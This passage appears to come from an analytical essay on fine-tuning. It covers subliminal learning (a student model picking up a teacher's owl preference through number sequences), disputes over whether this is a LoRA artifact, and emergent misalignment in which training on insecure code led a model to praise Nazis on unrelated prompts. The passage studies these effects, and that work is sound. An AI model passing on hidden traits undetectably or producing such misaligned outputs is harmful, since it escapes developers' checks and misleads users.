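The proposed explanation nevertheless involves weights. Amir Zur and colleagues (2025) found that prompting a model to love owls also makes certain unrelated tokens more likely, and that those tokens appear more often in the teacher's numbers. The student would then learn the preference from how often each number appears, which is part of that number's effective weight. Consistent with this, Tan and colleagues found that an instruction to hate owls during training blocked the preference, while an instruction to love birds did not. The student may therefore have learned to favour the word "owl" more than an attitude towards the animal. Even if effective weights carry the preference, nobody could recognise it by looking at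 them.

Researchers dispute how general the effect is. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), it arises from low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters and freezes the rest. If so, training the whole network on the same numbers, weighted the same way, would not pass on the preference. The clearest demonstrations used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, whose exact procedure is not public.

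### How much the weights view has to concede

A supporter of the weights view can answer that an update is a weight times a gradient, and the gradient depends on the prompt, the response and the current model. The same insecure code therefore makes two different examples, depending on whether the user asked for it. The view is only that weights explain the differences between methods trained on the same examples. Emergent misalignment and subliminal learning concern how training on some prompts affects responses to others. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning should have the same effects if their examples, weights and starting models match, because they use the same gradient.

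This reply is sound, and none of the experiments above contradicts it. The dispute over LoRA comes closest, but it is about which parameters a developer trains and could arise with any method.

But this reply considerably weakens the claim that methods differ mainly in their weights, because it makes the prompt a fourth factor alongside the writer, the judge and the weighting rule. In these experiments, the prompt had effects as large as those of most changes in weights. Developers also use it to distinguish methods, as in inoculation and in conditional training, which marked each pretraining passage as good or bad. If methods were classified only by their weights, an inoculated run and an ordinary one would count as the same method.

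The concession matters most for safety. A developer can check which responses received a high weight and use the covariance rule to predict what will become more common on the training prompts. In Betley and colleagues' experiment, that check would have found the insecure code but would not have predicted the praise for Nazis, which appeared on prompts that had no training examples.
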